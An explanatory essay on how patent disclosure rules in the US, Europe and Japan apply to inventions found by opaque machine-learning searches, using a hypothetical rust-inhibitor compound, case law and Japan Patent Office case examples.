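# Patent Disclosure for Inventions Found by Opaque Models: Enablement and Written Description

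## What a patent must disclose, and what an opaque model search is

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor must publish a description that lets others in the field repeat the work. Machine-learning models strain this arrangement because they propose drug molecules, alloys and circuit layouts that people then make and test, and often nobody can explain the proposals. Whether an honest inventor can still write the description depends on what the law requires inventors to explain and what an inventor who used such a model does not know.

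### The patent bargain

*Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore 2019) describes the American patent system as a quid pro quo. The patentee gets exclusive rights from the date the patent issues until twenty years after filing. The public gets the technical details as soon as the document is published, and may use the invention freely once the term ends. Until then, anyone may use those details for any purpose outside the claims.

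A patent's claims are the numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not make, use or sell. Everything before them is the specification, which describes the invention. The claims can cover far more than the specification describes. An application for a glue might spend forty pages on one recipe and then claim, in three lines, every glue that contains a certain starch. Courts and examiners use disclosure law to limit how far claims can exceed the description, and they have to balance two competing aims. Masur and Ouellette (2025) write in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law* that the rules keep patentees from owning things they did not really invent, but that a patent confined to exactly what the inventor made would be nearly worthless. They also worry about people who use generative AI to collect patents without giving the public what it is owed in return.

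Examiners and judges measure a patent's description against an imagined reader called the skilled person, an ordinary practitioner of the field. For judging whether an invention was obvious, the Japan Patent Office assumes in *Case Examples for AI-Related Technologies* that this person has the field's common knowledge, can use ordinary research methods and has ordinary creativity in choosing materials. It allows that a "team of experts" may sometimes be a better model. In *The Enablement Requirement*, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) advises its examiners to define the field by the problem the invention solves, rather than by industry or trade. A patent on a rust inhibitor found by a neural network therefore seems to be addressed to people who work on preventing rust, who need not know anything about neural networks.

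A specification must meet the disclosure requirements on the day it is filed, and the applicant cannot add new matter afterwards. The USPTO notes that a specification that would have failed if filed in January 1990 might succeed if filed in January 1996, because skilled people knew more by then. An applicant may still submit later experiments to show that the invention works, provided those experiments followed the guidance in the original text and what skilled people already knew.

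An examiner can refuse an application whose disclosure falls short, but must first give reasons for doubting it. After grant, a competitor or anyone else accused of infringement can defend under 35 U.S.C. § 282 by showing that the patent fails the disclosure rules, but bears the burden of proof. A patentee who loses has no exclusive rights under the invalid claims, even if the product works and sells well, and cannot make the published information secret again.

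### The American duties

In the United States, Section 112 of the patent statute requires a patent's specification to contain "a written description of the invention" and an account of how to make and use it, in terms that "enable any person skilled in the art" to do both. It also requires "the best mode contemplated by the inventor". Courts have found three separate duties in this language.

Enablement requires a patent to teach a skilled person to make and use what it claims without undue experimentation. The phrase "undue experimentation" is not in the statute but descends from a 1916 Supreme Court case, *Minerals Separation v. Hyde*, in which the justices asked whether the experimentation a reader would need was unreasonable. Some experimentation is allowed, and the inventor need not deliver a commercially perfected product or explain what everyone in the field knows.

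Written description is the duty to show that the inventor possessed the claimed invention on the filing date. The 1967 case *In re Ruschig*, cited in the USPTO's *Guidelines for the Examination of Patent Applications* on written description, shows how this differs from enablement. The applicants claimed a compound that a chemist would have obtained by replacing the n-butylamine in one of their examples with the closely related n-propylamine. A chemist could have made the compound, but the application never described it, and the court ruled against them: "there is no such disclosure, easy though it is to imagine it." The USPTO also warns that describing an invention only by its function may fail this duty when neither the patent nor knowledge in the field links that function to a structure.

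The best mode requirement obliges inventors to disclose the best way they know of, at filing, to carry out the invention. According to the USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement*, examiners rarely see the evidence they would need to object, and since September 2011 nobody can invalidate a patent on this ground. The test also starts from the inventor's state of mind, so it would seem not to cover a preference that exists only in a model's scores and that no inventor shares.

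### The Wands factors

How much experimentation is undue? In *In re Wands* (1988), a dispute over antibodies for detecting hepatitis B, the Federal Circuit (the appeals court for American patent cases) set out eight considerations, which the USPTO explains along these lines:

- Breadth of the claims: how much territory they cover. A wider claim needs more teaching.
- Nature of the invention: the kind of subject matter, which is the backdrop for the rest.
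- State of the prior art: what skilled people knew about the subject on the filing date.
- Level of ordinary skill: how capable the ordinary practitioner is.
- Predictability: whether a skilled person can readily foresee what a change will do. One example may support a broad claim in mechanics. In chemistry it usually will not.
- Direction from the inventor: how much the specification tells the reader about what to do. The less the field knows, the more it must tell.
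- Working examples: whether the inventor ran the experiment. Applicants may also include prophetic examples, which describe experiments nobody has carried out, if the wording does not pass them off as real. The lack of a working example is never enough on its own for a rejection.
- Quantity of experimentation: how much work remains for the reader. Time and money do not settle it. In one case, studies costing about $50,000 and taking six to twelve months were not enough by themselves to make the experimentation undue.

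The examiner has to weigh all the evidence together, and the USPTO calls it improper to decide on one factor while ignoring the others. Wands won because the methods were well known, the skill in the field was high and the specification gave plenty of guidance. He had also run the whole procedure three times and got at least one suitable antibody each time. The factors still apply after *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using them for every technology.

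Predictability is the factor that needs the most attention for inventions that come from models. The USPTO defines it by what a skilled person can foresee, so a field is still unpredictable if no chemist in it can forecast a compound's behaviour, even if a company's private model does so very well.

### Europe and Japan

Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, titled *Disclosure of the invention* in the European Patent Office (EPO) edition, requires an applicant to disclose the invention "in a manner sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry it out. Lawyers call this duty sufficiency of disclosure. *Sufficiency of disclosure*, a chapter of the EPO's digest of appeal decisions, states that the applicant must give at least one way of carrying out the invention, and that one way is enough only if it lets a skilled person work across the whole range of the claim without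 undue burden.

An earlier edition of the office's examination guidelines, in a chapter also called *Sufficiency of disclosure*, allows a limited amount of trial and error, for instance in an unexplored field. Under these guidelines, examiners who object must have serious doubts supported by verifiable facts. Applicants should describe function as well as structure, unless the function is immediately apparent. They can do this by saying what the parts do, without explaining why they work.

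Europe has no separate duty called written description, but other rules serve some of the same purposes. Article 138 (*Revocation of European patents* in the EPO's edition) lists insufficient disclosure and subject-matter that goes beyond what the applicant originally filed as separate grounds for revoking a patent.

Japan has two disclosure requirements and divides them differently. Under the enablement requirement, Article 36(4)(i) of the patent law, a skilled person must be able to make and use a claimed product, or use a claimed process. Under the support requirement, Article 36(6)(i), a claim must not extend beyond what a skilled person would recognise from the description as actually solving the invention's problem. The Japan Patent Office illustrates this with a hypothetical system that estimates a person's weight from their height and a photograph of their face. The applicant shows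 a statistical correlation between the angle of the jaw and cheek and body mass index. A claim limited to that angle passes, but a claim covering any feature of face shape fails both requirements because neither the description nor common knowledge shows that other features correlate with weight.

### How an opaque search runs

In an opaque search, a trained model proposes or ranks candidates for reasons nobody can state. The search usually starts with training data from past measurements. Each record pairs a candidate *x*, such as a molecule described by its atoms and bonds, with a measured value *y*, such as how much the molecule slows rust.

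Developers use those records to fit a predictor, a function *f* that estimates the property from the structure. The function has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them gradually to reduce the total error, for instance the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over all the records. The result is a formula that a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second but that no one can put into words.

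The search then needs candidates, which may come from a library (a fixed list of structures) or a generator (a second model that produces new ones). The predictor scores every candidate and software sorts them by score. People remove the ones that look toxic, expensive or already known, and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

Suppose the generator produces 500,000 molecules, of which 1,000 would work, and the team tests the 200 ranked highest. If 40 of those succeed, the search has a precision of 20 percent (the share of flagged candidates that work) and a recall of 4 percent (the share of all working candidates that it flagged). Testing 200 at random would yield fewer than one success on average. In practice the team learns its precision but can only guess at its recall, because nobody tests the other 499,800.

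The last steps are ordinary. Chemists synthesise the molecules, or a foundry fabricates the circuits, and some candidates drop out because nobody can make them. Researchers test the rest, and often add the results to the training data and repeat the search.

A model can be opaque without being secret. Even if a developer publishes every parameter of a predictor, no one may be able to say why it scored one molecule above another. Synthesis and testing are not opaque, because they produce ordinary laboratory records, which supply most of what goes into a specification.

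### What the inventor does not know

When people say that "nobody understands" such an invention, they can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, a small firm wants an additive that protects steel pipes from salt water. It licenses a predictor from a software vendor, runs the search with the numbers above, and finds that the best of its 40 successes, compound K, cuts metal loss by 90 percent. It files a patent application that gives K's structure, a synthesis, a dose and the test results, with a single claim to K.

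The firm's chemist cannot explain why the predictor ranked K eleventh rather than thousands of places lower. The explanation lies in the model's calculations and might have little to do with rust. Perhaps K resembles a family of compounds that one laboratory happened to measure under gentle conditions, and K turned out well by luck.

She also doesn't know how K protects the steel. It might form a film on the surface, or it might use up the oxygen in the water. This is ignorance of the mechanism, a gap in what people know about steel and K, and she would have it even if she had found K by spilling it on a pipe. Inventors had this kind of ignorance long before machine learning. Seymore imagines an inventor who cures stomach ulcers with penicillin without knowing which bacteria, if any, cause them, and American law lets such an inventor have a patent.

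Finally, the vendor never told the firm which measurements it trained the model on or how. The firm therefore doesn't know how the model was built, but the vendor does and could write it down.

Resolving one of these unknowns may not resolve the others. Microscope images might later establish the mechanism without explaining why the model chose what it did. An open model with public training data would show the chemist how the model was built, but would not explain its choice or the mechanism.

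Which gap matters legally depends on what the firm claims. A rival who wants to make K needs its structure, synthesis and dose, but none of the missing knowledge. If the firm claims every compound that halves the corrosion of steel in salt water, the reader has to find the compounds other than K, and might need a mechanism, or a reliable reason for the pick, to tell working compounds from useless ones. If the vendor instead claims its method of training a model to find rust inhibitors, it has to teach how to build the model. For such inventions, according to Mondaq's *2026 EPO guidelines how the EPO is approaching AI in practice*, the EPO now reminds applicants to disclose their mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the stated results.

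## Whether the search or the mechanism has to be explained

The chemist who found compound K does not have to explain how it protects steel. American judges settled that in a nineteenth-century dispute over water wells and have repeated it since. They have considered how an inventor arrived at an invention much less often, and some lawyers and scholars now think a search nobody can follow may be a reason to refuse the patent.

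### Inventors who did not know why

In 1868 Nelson Green patented a well that needed no digging. The user drove a rod into the ground until it reached water, replaced it with a tube and attached a pump. Earth packed tightly around the tube, so pumping created a vacuum and atmospheric pressure pushed water in from the surrounding ground. Green's patent did not explain this theory, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Eames v. Andrews* (1887), one of the Driven-Well Cases. The justices adopted a lower-court judge's remark that the scientific principle is "only the why and the wherefore". It did not matter whether the inventor knew the principle, or whether others disputed his account of it, as long as a reader could reproduce the invention.

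Green's opponents also objected that his original patent never mentioned an airtight seal, on which the effect depends. The Supreme Court answered that driving a tube usually produces the seal, because the earth clings to it. A reader who followed the directions would get one "whether he consciously intended to do so or not." For inventions that come from models, this answer is probably more useful than the famous phrase. Neither Green nor his reader had to know about the mechanism, because anyone who carried out the instructions would trigger it.

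Six months later, in *Andrews v. Hovey*, the same court struck down the patent because people had used such wells in public for too long before Green applied.

Arthur Grant's 1896 patent covered a rubber carriage tire that two wires held in a sloping metal channel. The patent's owners attributed the tire's success to its ability to tip under a sideways blow and then settle back into place. Grant had not mentioned this in the patent. A rival that copied the tire argued that Grant had not known about the tipping and so had not really invented anything. The U.S. Supreme Court replied in *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911) that a patentee may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and the result". It added that he must still describe the invention clearly and "must not put forth a puzzle for invention or experiment to solve".

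*Diamond Rubber* does not settle the question, though people quote it as if it did. The justices doubted that Grant, the patentee, was ignorant of how his tire worked, and they admitted that their discussion might be broader than the rival's argument required. Grant's side also conceded that his claims covered little beyond the exact tire in the drawings, so the Court was excusing ignorance in an inventor with narrow claims.

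Joseph Newman applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input", and attributed the surplus to gyroscopic particles from the machine's atoms. According to the district court's opinion in *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the patent office's appeal board doubted that the motor could exceed 100 percent efficiency, but not that a skilled worker could build it from Newman's description. The court appointed a special master to review the evidence, who found no support for Newman's theory but thought he had shown that the machine worked, and would have allowed a patent if he met the other requirements. The National Bureau of Standards then measured the machine's efficiency at between 27 and 77 percent, and Newman lost the case.

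Newman lost again on appeal in the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989). The opinion is the source of the modern rule that inventors can get a patent without knowing "how or why the invention works." He could have had a wrong theory, or no theory, and still won if the machine had produced the surplus energy he claimed.

Joyce Cortright found that people grew hair after rubbing their scalps with Bag Balm, an ointment for softening cows' udders, and she sought a patent on the treatment. The patent office's board rejected claim 1, which covered rubbing in the ointment "to restore hair growth", because it took the phrase to mean a full head of hair and her examples reported less. The Federal Circuit reversed in *In re Cortright* (1999), reading the phrase to mean more hair than before. Cortright had said to use about a teaspoon a day and expect results in about a month, which was all a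 skilled person needed to know.

Cortright's claim 15 covered rubbing in the same ointment to offset the effects of low levels of male hormone at the papilla, the base of the hair follicle. The Federal Circuit held that the board was wrong to demand proof of what caused the hair to grow, but the court still rejected this claim. Nobody had observed the ointment reaching the papilla or offsetting the effects of low hormone levels, and her application stated only that she "surmises" it did.

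The two claims describe nearly the same act, but Cortright lost claim 15 because she had written her guess about the mechanism into it. Anyone who works with a chatbot runs the same risk, since a language model will produce, within seconds, a fluent explanation of why compound K works. If the firm's attorney puts that explanation into a claim, the firm needs observations to back it. If the attorney puts it in the description, marked as a belief, it does little harm, just as Cortright's guesses did little harm to claim 1.

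Seymore gives patent law's preference for early filing as a justification for not requiring inventors to explain the mechanism. An inventor who had to work it out first would file later, and the public would wait longer to learn how to make and use the invention. He thinks the drawbacks outweigh this benefit, because when inventors don't explain the mechanism, other researchers have to work it out themselves and may need the patentee's licence to do so. He proposes rewarding inventors who disclose it voluntarily.

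### The case against a search nobody can repeat

None of these decisions depended on how the inventor had found the invention. *Enabling AI-Assisted Inventions and the Black-Box Problem* (2024), from the law firm Haug Partners, argues that this can matter. The USPTO views an AI system as a tool like any other, but people can understand and rebuild most tools, even complicated ones. They might not be able to do so with some AI systems, even if they can see the algorithm, the training data and the finished model, because researchers do not fully understand how these systems operate. If an inventor needs a customised tool to make the invention and nobody can recreate the tool, the specification does not enable anyone to make the invention, and the patent is invalid.

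The firm recommends interpretable models where practical. Otherwise, it suggests that applicants might deposit parts of the system for others to download, as they already deposit samples of living material that others could not reproduce from a written description.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that when people cannot follow the logic of the inventive process, an applicant may describe a successful outcome but leave out the steps or parameters that a skilled person needs to replicate it. They compare this with claims to a computer that performs some function, which American courts hold invalid when the patentee discloses no algorithm for performing it.

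A rival who has a predictor's parameters and the list of candidates can rerun it and get the same ranking without understanding how it works. So "nobody can reproduce it" does not follow from "nobody understands it", as the Haug argument assumes. Secrecy and the chance involved in training more often prevent reproduction. If the vendor had trained its predictor from a different random starting point, K might have ranked four-hundredth, and the chemist would never have tested it.

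Even if that happened, a rival with the patent could still make K, because the patent discloses its structure and synthesis. The argument depends on the phrase "needed to make the invention", but the firm needed the predictor only to find K. It made K with ordinary reagents in an ordinary laboratory. Section 112 does not require applicants to describe how they discovered an invention.

Some loose language in the case law could support requiring applicants to explain the search. Seymore quotes a 1965 decision, *In re Isaacs*, in which the judges wrote that an applicant need only enable a skilled person to duplicate the inventor's efforts, which could include the search. Later judges have been more careful. In *National Recovery*, a 1999 Federal Circuit decision, the test was whether a skilled person who follows the steps in the specification can "replicate the claimed invention without undue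 experimentation", as quoted in *Patent Defenses*, a digest of cases by the law firm Klarquist. Congress took a similar view of obviousness in Section 103 of the patent statute, under which how someone made an invention does not count against its patentability.

The objection is strong when the model is part of the manufacturing process. Imagine a steelmaker whose neural network reads sensors in a furnace and resets the temperature every minute. If one recorded schedule of temperatures gives good steel every time, the steelmaker can disclose the schedule without describing the network. But if each batch needs a different schedule that only the network can work out, a reader without the network cannot make the steel, and the disclosure is the kind of puzzle that the Supreme Court ruled out in *Diamond Rubber*.

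### What a reader must be able to reproduce

Whether the search matters therefore depends on what the applicant claims. The table below applies this to four claims that the firm or its vendor might write.

| What the firm claims | What a reader must be able to reproduce | Must the firm explain the search? | Must the firm explain how K works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: compound K | K, from its structure and a synthesis, with at least one use | No | No |
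| Use: protecting steel from salt water with K | The protection, at a stated dose and in stated conditions | No | No |
| The same use, with the mechanism written into the claim | The protection and the mechanism | No | Yes, and the application must show that the mechanism really occurs |
| Search method: training a predictor and testing the candidates it ranks highest | The search, with whatever success rate the firm claims | It must explain how to build or obtain the model and run it, though not why the model prefers one molecule to another | No |

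Mukherjee and Chang's comparison with undisclosed algorithms fits the last row well. A company that claims a computer for performing a function but keeps the algorithm secret has withheld part of what it claims. So has a vendor that claims its search but keeps the training data secret, and European appeal judges have already refused a patent to an applicant who did not describe suitable training data. The comparison does not fit compound K, because the firm does not claim a computer.

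The table leaves out claims to a whole class of compounds, whose readers may need something like the search after all.

### Why best mode does not reach the search

The best mode requirement does not force the firm to disclose the predictor either, mainly because the requirement concerns carrying out the claimed invention. The firm carries out a claim to K by making K and putting it into salt water, and it does not use the predictor for either step, however good the predictor is.

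A best mode violation also requires that the applicant knew of a better mode than the one disclosed and concealed it, as the Federal Circuit explained in *Hybritech v. Monoclonal Antibodies* (1986). That case is a good precedent for model searches because it too involved a laborious search, in which a company screened antibodies to find suitable ones. The only evidence close to concealment was employees' testimony that skilled people did the screening and that it took a lot of labour, and the court did not think this amounted to hiding anything.

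An inventor can still break the rule. If the chemist knows that K works best with a particular solvent, she has to name the solvent. This holds even if the predictor recommended it and she came to agree, because the preference is now hers, but she need not mention the predictor's suggestion. A vendor that claims its search method has to disclose the training set and settings it believes are best, because it uses them to carry out what it claims. But a breach has had little consequence since 2011.

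### Possessing an invention without understanding it

The written description requirement sounds more threatening because applicants must show that they possessed the invention. Mukherjee and Chang ask whether a human can truly possess an invention when an AI was central to conceiving it. That is a fair question in ordinary speech, but possession has a narrower meaning in patent law. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the full Federal Circuit tied it to what a skilled reader finds in the document itself, not to the inventor's private understanding. A confused chemist who draws K's structure correctly and includes a synthesis and test results therefore has possession of K, while a brilliant one who omits the structure does not.

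An applicant who has a model but no result does fail the duty, because a claim to whatever the model will later select describes only a hoped-for result. If the firm had licensed the predictor and filed before running it, it could have described the search in great detail, but not K.

### Who conceived compound K

A patent also needs a human inventor, meaning someone who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act" and require the inventor to have had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Inventorship is separate from disclosure, so an application that meets every disclosure requirement can still fail because nobody qualifies as the inventor.

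Conception does not require understanding either. *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994) concerned the use of the drug AZT against HIV. The company's researchers had the idea and drafted a patent application before government scientists reported that the drug worked against the virus in human cells. The Federal Circuit held that, for most of the patents in the case, the company's researchers had conceived the invention before they knew it would work. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the same court held that the inventor of a new chemical must be able to define the compound and describe how to obtain it. A reader needs roughly the same information for the product claim in the table, so the chemist who can write an enabling description of K knows enough about it to have conceived it.

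It is harder to decide whether a person who uses a model formed the idea or merely received it. The best-known dispute did not answer this, because Stephen Thaler denied that any human had invented anything. Mukherjee and Chang observe that his denial made the legal questions fairly easy. Thaler built DABUS, a system in which one neural network generates variations on its training data and another evaluates them, and named it as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency beacon. The Federal Circuit decided in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a natural person, and authorities in Britain and at the EPO reached the same result. South Africa, which does not examine applications in substance, granted the patent. The Federal Circuit expressly left open whether inventions that people make with AI assistance can be patented.

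The USPTO first issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. According to Haug Partners, who quote the guidance, a person who used an AI system could be an inventor if they "significantly contributed to the claimed invention". Examiners applied the test that courts use to decide whether a human collaborator contributed enough to be a joint inventor. Recognising that an AI's output was an invention was not necessarily enough, but someone who then ran a successful experiment with the output might qualify.

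In November 2025 the USPTO replaced that guidance with a revised version. Examiners now treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and apply the same conception standard as for any other invention. They use the joint-inventor test only when several humans worked together. In effect, they no longer weigh the chemist's contribution against the predictor's. They ask whether she had a specific, settled idea of K, not just a general goal such as finding something that stops rust.

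She seems to pass, because she read the structure, judged it worth making and saw in the test results what it did. Courts accept that in unpredictable fields conception may not be complete until an experiment succeeds, which also helps her because the experiment was hers. She would be wise to keep dated notes of what she asked for, which candidates she rejected and when she first recognised that K worked.

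The revised guidance does not bind the courts, and a judge could still be troubled by how little she contributed. If a human colleague had given her K's structure and predicted that it would stop rust, the colleague would be an inventor and she might not be. Treating the predictor as an instrument avoids this result because it leaves no colleague to count as the inventor. Mukherjee and Chang argue that when an AI clearly performed the core conception, no one legally counts as having conceived the invention under present law. They would change the law so that the person who directed the work and reduced the invention to practice becomes the inventor of record, even if the decisive insight came from the machine.

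An applicant who files a model's output without reading it has the weakest case. A firm might have a generator propose 500,000 structures, attach a machine-written synthesis to each and file them all unread. A skilled reader could perhaps make any one of them from the text. But no human had a definite idea of any particular molecule on the filing date, and if one of them later turned out to stop rust, the firm would struggle to name its inventor.

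## Showing that a predicted product works

The firm tested compound K before it filed, so it can report in its application that K cut metal loss by 90 percent. It could have filed weeks earlier, as soon as the predictor finished its ranking, with K's structure, a synthesis and a forecast of how well K would protect steel. Patent offices differ on how much weight to give such a forecast.

### Japan's rule on predicted products

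Japan has the clearest official answer. Under the Japan Patent Office's *Case Examples pertinent to AI-related technology*, an applicant who only presumes that a product has some function, because an AI predicted it, normally fails both the enablement and the support requirements. The description has to report a test of that function on a product somebody actually made, unless the prediction can substitute for a test. Training slides from the Japan Patent Office set out three ways to comply, any one of which can be enough:

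- The applicant made the product and reports how it performed.
- Someone has verified the accuracy of the model's predictions, in the description or in another document.
- Skilled people already accepted, on the filing date, that such predictions can replace tests on real products.

The office explains the rule through hypothetical applications. Case 51 concerns an anaerobic adhesive, a glue that hardens when cut off from air. The applicant trained a neural network on known recipes and their strength after five minutes and 24 hours. The network predicted that a mixture with 0.08 to 3.2 percent of compound A and 0.001 to 1 percent of compound B would reach at least 30 percent of its 24-hour strength within five minutes. The only claim covers the mixtures in those ranges that set this fast. The applicant explained how to measure the strength but never made any of these mixtures.

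The office refuses the claim under both requirements. Skilled people knew that the ingredients of such glues interact closely and that a fast early cure is hard to control. Nobody had checked the network's accuracy, and people in the field did not accept predictions in place of experiments.

A reader could mix this glue in an afternoon by following the recipe in the claim, but has no good reason to expect it to set in five minutes. Nelson Green didn't know why his driven well worked, but people who followed his directions got water, whereas nobody knows whether the directions in Case 51 produce a fast glue. Even one successful batch might not have been enough to support the whole claim, because the claim allows the amount of A to vary 40-fold and the amount of B a thousandfold.

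In Case 52, the applicant wanted a fluorescent compound that emits most strongly between 540 and 560 nanometres, with a fluorescence lifetime of 5 to 20 microseconds. A model trained on known compounds proposed two new structures, A and B. The applicant made A and measured a peak of 545 nanometres and a lifetime of 12 microseconds, but never made B. The office treats the three claims differently:

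- Claim 1 covers every fluorescent compound with the target properties. It fails, because nobody can tell which compounds other than A have them, or how to make those compounds.
- Claim 2 covers compound A. It passes, because the applicant described a synthesis, carried it out and measured the result.
- Claim 3 covers compound B. It fails because nobody had measured B's light, and also because the description gives no way to make it. B does not resemble A or any other known compound, so a chemist could not work out either from them.

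The applicant argues that A's success verified the model, so the model's prediction is evidence that B works too. The office replies that one correct prediction does not show that the model predicts accurately for other compounds. That seems right, because even if only three in ten of a model's picks work, its first pick has a three-in-ten chance of working.

The applicant cannot save the claim in either case by making the product after filing and submitting the results. In Case 52 the office advises deleting claims 1 and 3 and keeping claim 2. If late tests counted, a firm could file on thousands of predictions, wait to see which ones came true, and take priority over whoever did the laboratory work in the meantime. The rule still seems harsh if B later turns out to emit exactly the predicted light.

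The Japan Patent Office was still presenting Case 52 in 2025, in *JPO's recent initiatives on the examination of AI-related inventions*. The example assumes that chemists do not accept a model's estimate in place of an experiment. That may stop being true in some fields, and applicants there could then rely on unverified predictions if they had evidence that the field had come to accept them by the time they filed.

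### What verified accuracy means

The Japan Patent Office does not say how accurate a model has to be. In a neighbouring example, about estimating how often substances cause skin allergies, it accepts a test on substances kept out of the training data, but prints blank circles in place of the percentages.

An applicant can report impressive figures for a predictor even when most of the candidates it flags do not work. Suppose a firm has 10,000 candidates, of which 50 work. A predictor with a recall of 80 percent flags 40 of the 50. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 100 of the 9,950 candidates that do not work. Only 40 of the roughly 140 flagged candidates work, so the precision is about 29 percent. If the firm files on one untested candidate from the list, that candidate will probably not work.

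The firm could still truthfully advertise its predictor as 99 percent accurate, because the predictor classifies about 9,890 of the 10,000 candidates correctly. But a program that rejected every candidate would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all candidates that work. The relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

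The table keeps the predictor the same and changes only the pool of 10,000 candidates.

| Candidates that work | Flagged and working | Flagged but not working | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

Researchers often test models on collections in which about half the compounds work, because such collections are convenient. An applicant who did this could truthfully report a precision of 99 percent, but that figure would not show how precise the model is in a search where one candidate in 200 works.

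In a real search nobody knows the base rate, so the simplest approach is to measure precision directly by drawing a random sample from the flagged list, making every compound in it and counting how many work. If the true precision were 90 percent or lower, a run of 29 successes would happen less than 5 percent of the time. An applicant who wants to show that more than nine in ten picks work therefore needs about 29 successes in a row, or a larger sample with a few failures, and the applicant in Case 52 had only one success.

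The test compounds also have to resemble the ones the applicant wants to claim. A model may do well on compounds held back from its training data because they are close relatives of the ones it trained on. That would be weak evidence that its prediction for compound B, which has no known relatives, is correct.

The predictor raised the firm's chance of success from 0.5 percent to 29 percent, which could save years of laboratory work. A predictor can therefore be useful for choosing what to test, even if its predictions are poor evidence that an untested candidate works.

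### The American rule against respectable guesses

American applicants may use prophetic examples, which gives them more freedom than Japanese applicants. The main limit on that freedom comes from the Federal Circuit's *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2005), a dispute over who was first entitled to claim treating prostate cancer with the drug finasteride.

Gary Rasmusson and a colleague filed their first application on treating prostate cancer with finasteride in April 1987, and eight more later. SmithKline had a filing date of June 1990, so Rasmusson needed to rely on one of his first three applications for an earlier date. Finasteride blocks an enzyme that converts testosterone into a more potent hormone called DHT. Published experiments showed that other drugs that block this enzyme worked against prostate cancer, but those drugs also interfered with testosterone directly,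 and nobody knew which effect was responsible. Rasmusson had no data on finasteride itself. The patent office's board found that a skilled person would not have believed the treatment worked until after August 1994, when Ruben Gittes reported successful results at a urology meeting.

Rasmusson argued that a doctor could give the drug without any experimentation, and that at most he had to show that success was "not implausible". The judges answered that under that standard people could get patents on "little more than respectable guesses as to the likelihood of their success". They added that when a guess proved correct, the reward would go to the person who made it instead of the person who showed that the treatment worked. Rasmusson lost his early filing dates even though he had guessed correctly.

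*Rasmusson* also shows that the mechanism matters when an inventor has no test results. The inventor then needs some other reason for skilled people to believe the claim, most obviously an accepted mechanism. Rasmusson's mechanism was in dispute, so it could not provide that reason. A firm that files a patent application based on an opaque predictor's score has neither test results nor a mechanism.

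The Federal Circuit also applied this reasoning in *Janssen Pharma v. Teva Pharma* (2009), where it upheld a ruling that a Janssen patent was invalid for lack of enablement. According to Weintraub's *Patent Enablement Requires More Than a Guess*, Janssen argued that it did not need test results because reasoning alone showed the treatment would be useful. The judges ignored the reasoning because it was not in the specification, which did no more than "state a hypothesis and propose testing". So an applicant who hopes to rely on a predictor's track record should probably include it in the specification.

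Courts accept indirect evidence that a product works. In *Cross v. Iizuka* (1985), the Federal Circuit allowed laboratory tests as evidence of a drug's usefulness because the results were reasonably correlated with activity in the body, and it did not require an exact correlation. An applicant might argue that a well-tested predictor deserves the same treatment. The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory test measures something about the claimed compound, whereas a predictor extrapolates from measurements of other compounds. The argument should fail if only 29 percent of the predictor's positive predictions are correct.

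In *Rasmusson*, the Federal Circuit also held that Rasmusson's untested European application, published in October 1988, could count as prior art against SmithKline's claims, because prior art need not show that a treatment works. An untested proposal that fails to earn a patent can therefore still prevent a later inventor who runs the tests from getting one. Publishing software-generated recipes and proposed uses for half a million molecules might block many patents in this way.

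### Examples that nobody carried out

American examiners seem to make little use of their power to ask for proof. The best evidence is Freilich's *Prophetic Patents* (2019), which analysed 12.3 million examples in 2,214,558 American chemistry and biology patents and applications. The USPTO tells applicants not to describe prophetic examples in the past tense, so Freilich wrote a program to sort examples by verb tense. She reports that 17 percent of the examples in granted patents were prophetic, and that about 6 percent of the patents with examples had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 examples by hand and found nine errors. In six of them the program had counted a prophetic example as real, so the true share of prophetic examples is probably a little higher than 17 percent.

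Freilich also read the examination records of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and that examiners had at some point rejected for lack of enablement or usefulness. None of the records mentioned the prophetic examples. In a sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, 41 percent gave detailed results, usually numbers, for experiments that nobody had done.

Scientists who cite prophetic examples seldom point out that they are hypothetical. She took 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and looked at how a scientific publication cited each one. In 99 cases the citation did not make clear that the work was hypothetical. Some of these citations were for general background, so the figure does not measure how often scientists were misled.

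Freilich found that with each extra prophetic example in a patent, the odds that the owner abandons it after four years rise by 9 percent. She did not test whether the predictions were correct. Owners might abandon patents because the experiments failed, but they also do so for commercial reasons.

Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, interviewed 26 American patent drafters. Those who used prophetic examples said they did so when there was no time or money to run the experiments before filing. They agreed that they could get equally strong patents if they labelled the examples as predictions. Some considered it an advantage that investors might mistake a prophetic example for a real one. Freilich and Ouellette propose a heading for these examples, such as "hypothetical experiment". Freilich would also require inventors to explain why they expect the experiment to work, and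 give them a grace period after filing to replace predictions with results.

A firm with a predictor could follow the American tense rule and still mislead readers more than before. The software produces a figure for every candidate, so an attorney could write that compound J "reduces metal loss by 84.6 percent" when no one has tested it, and the decimal place would make the figure look like a measurement.

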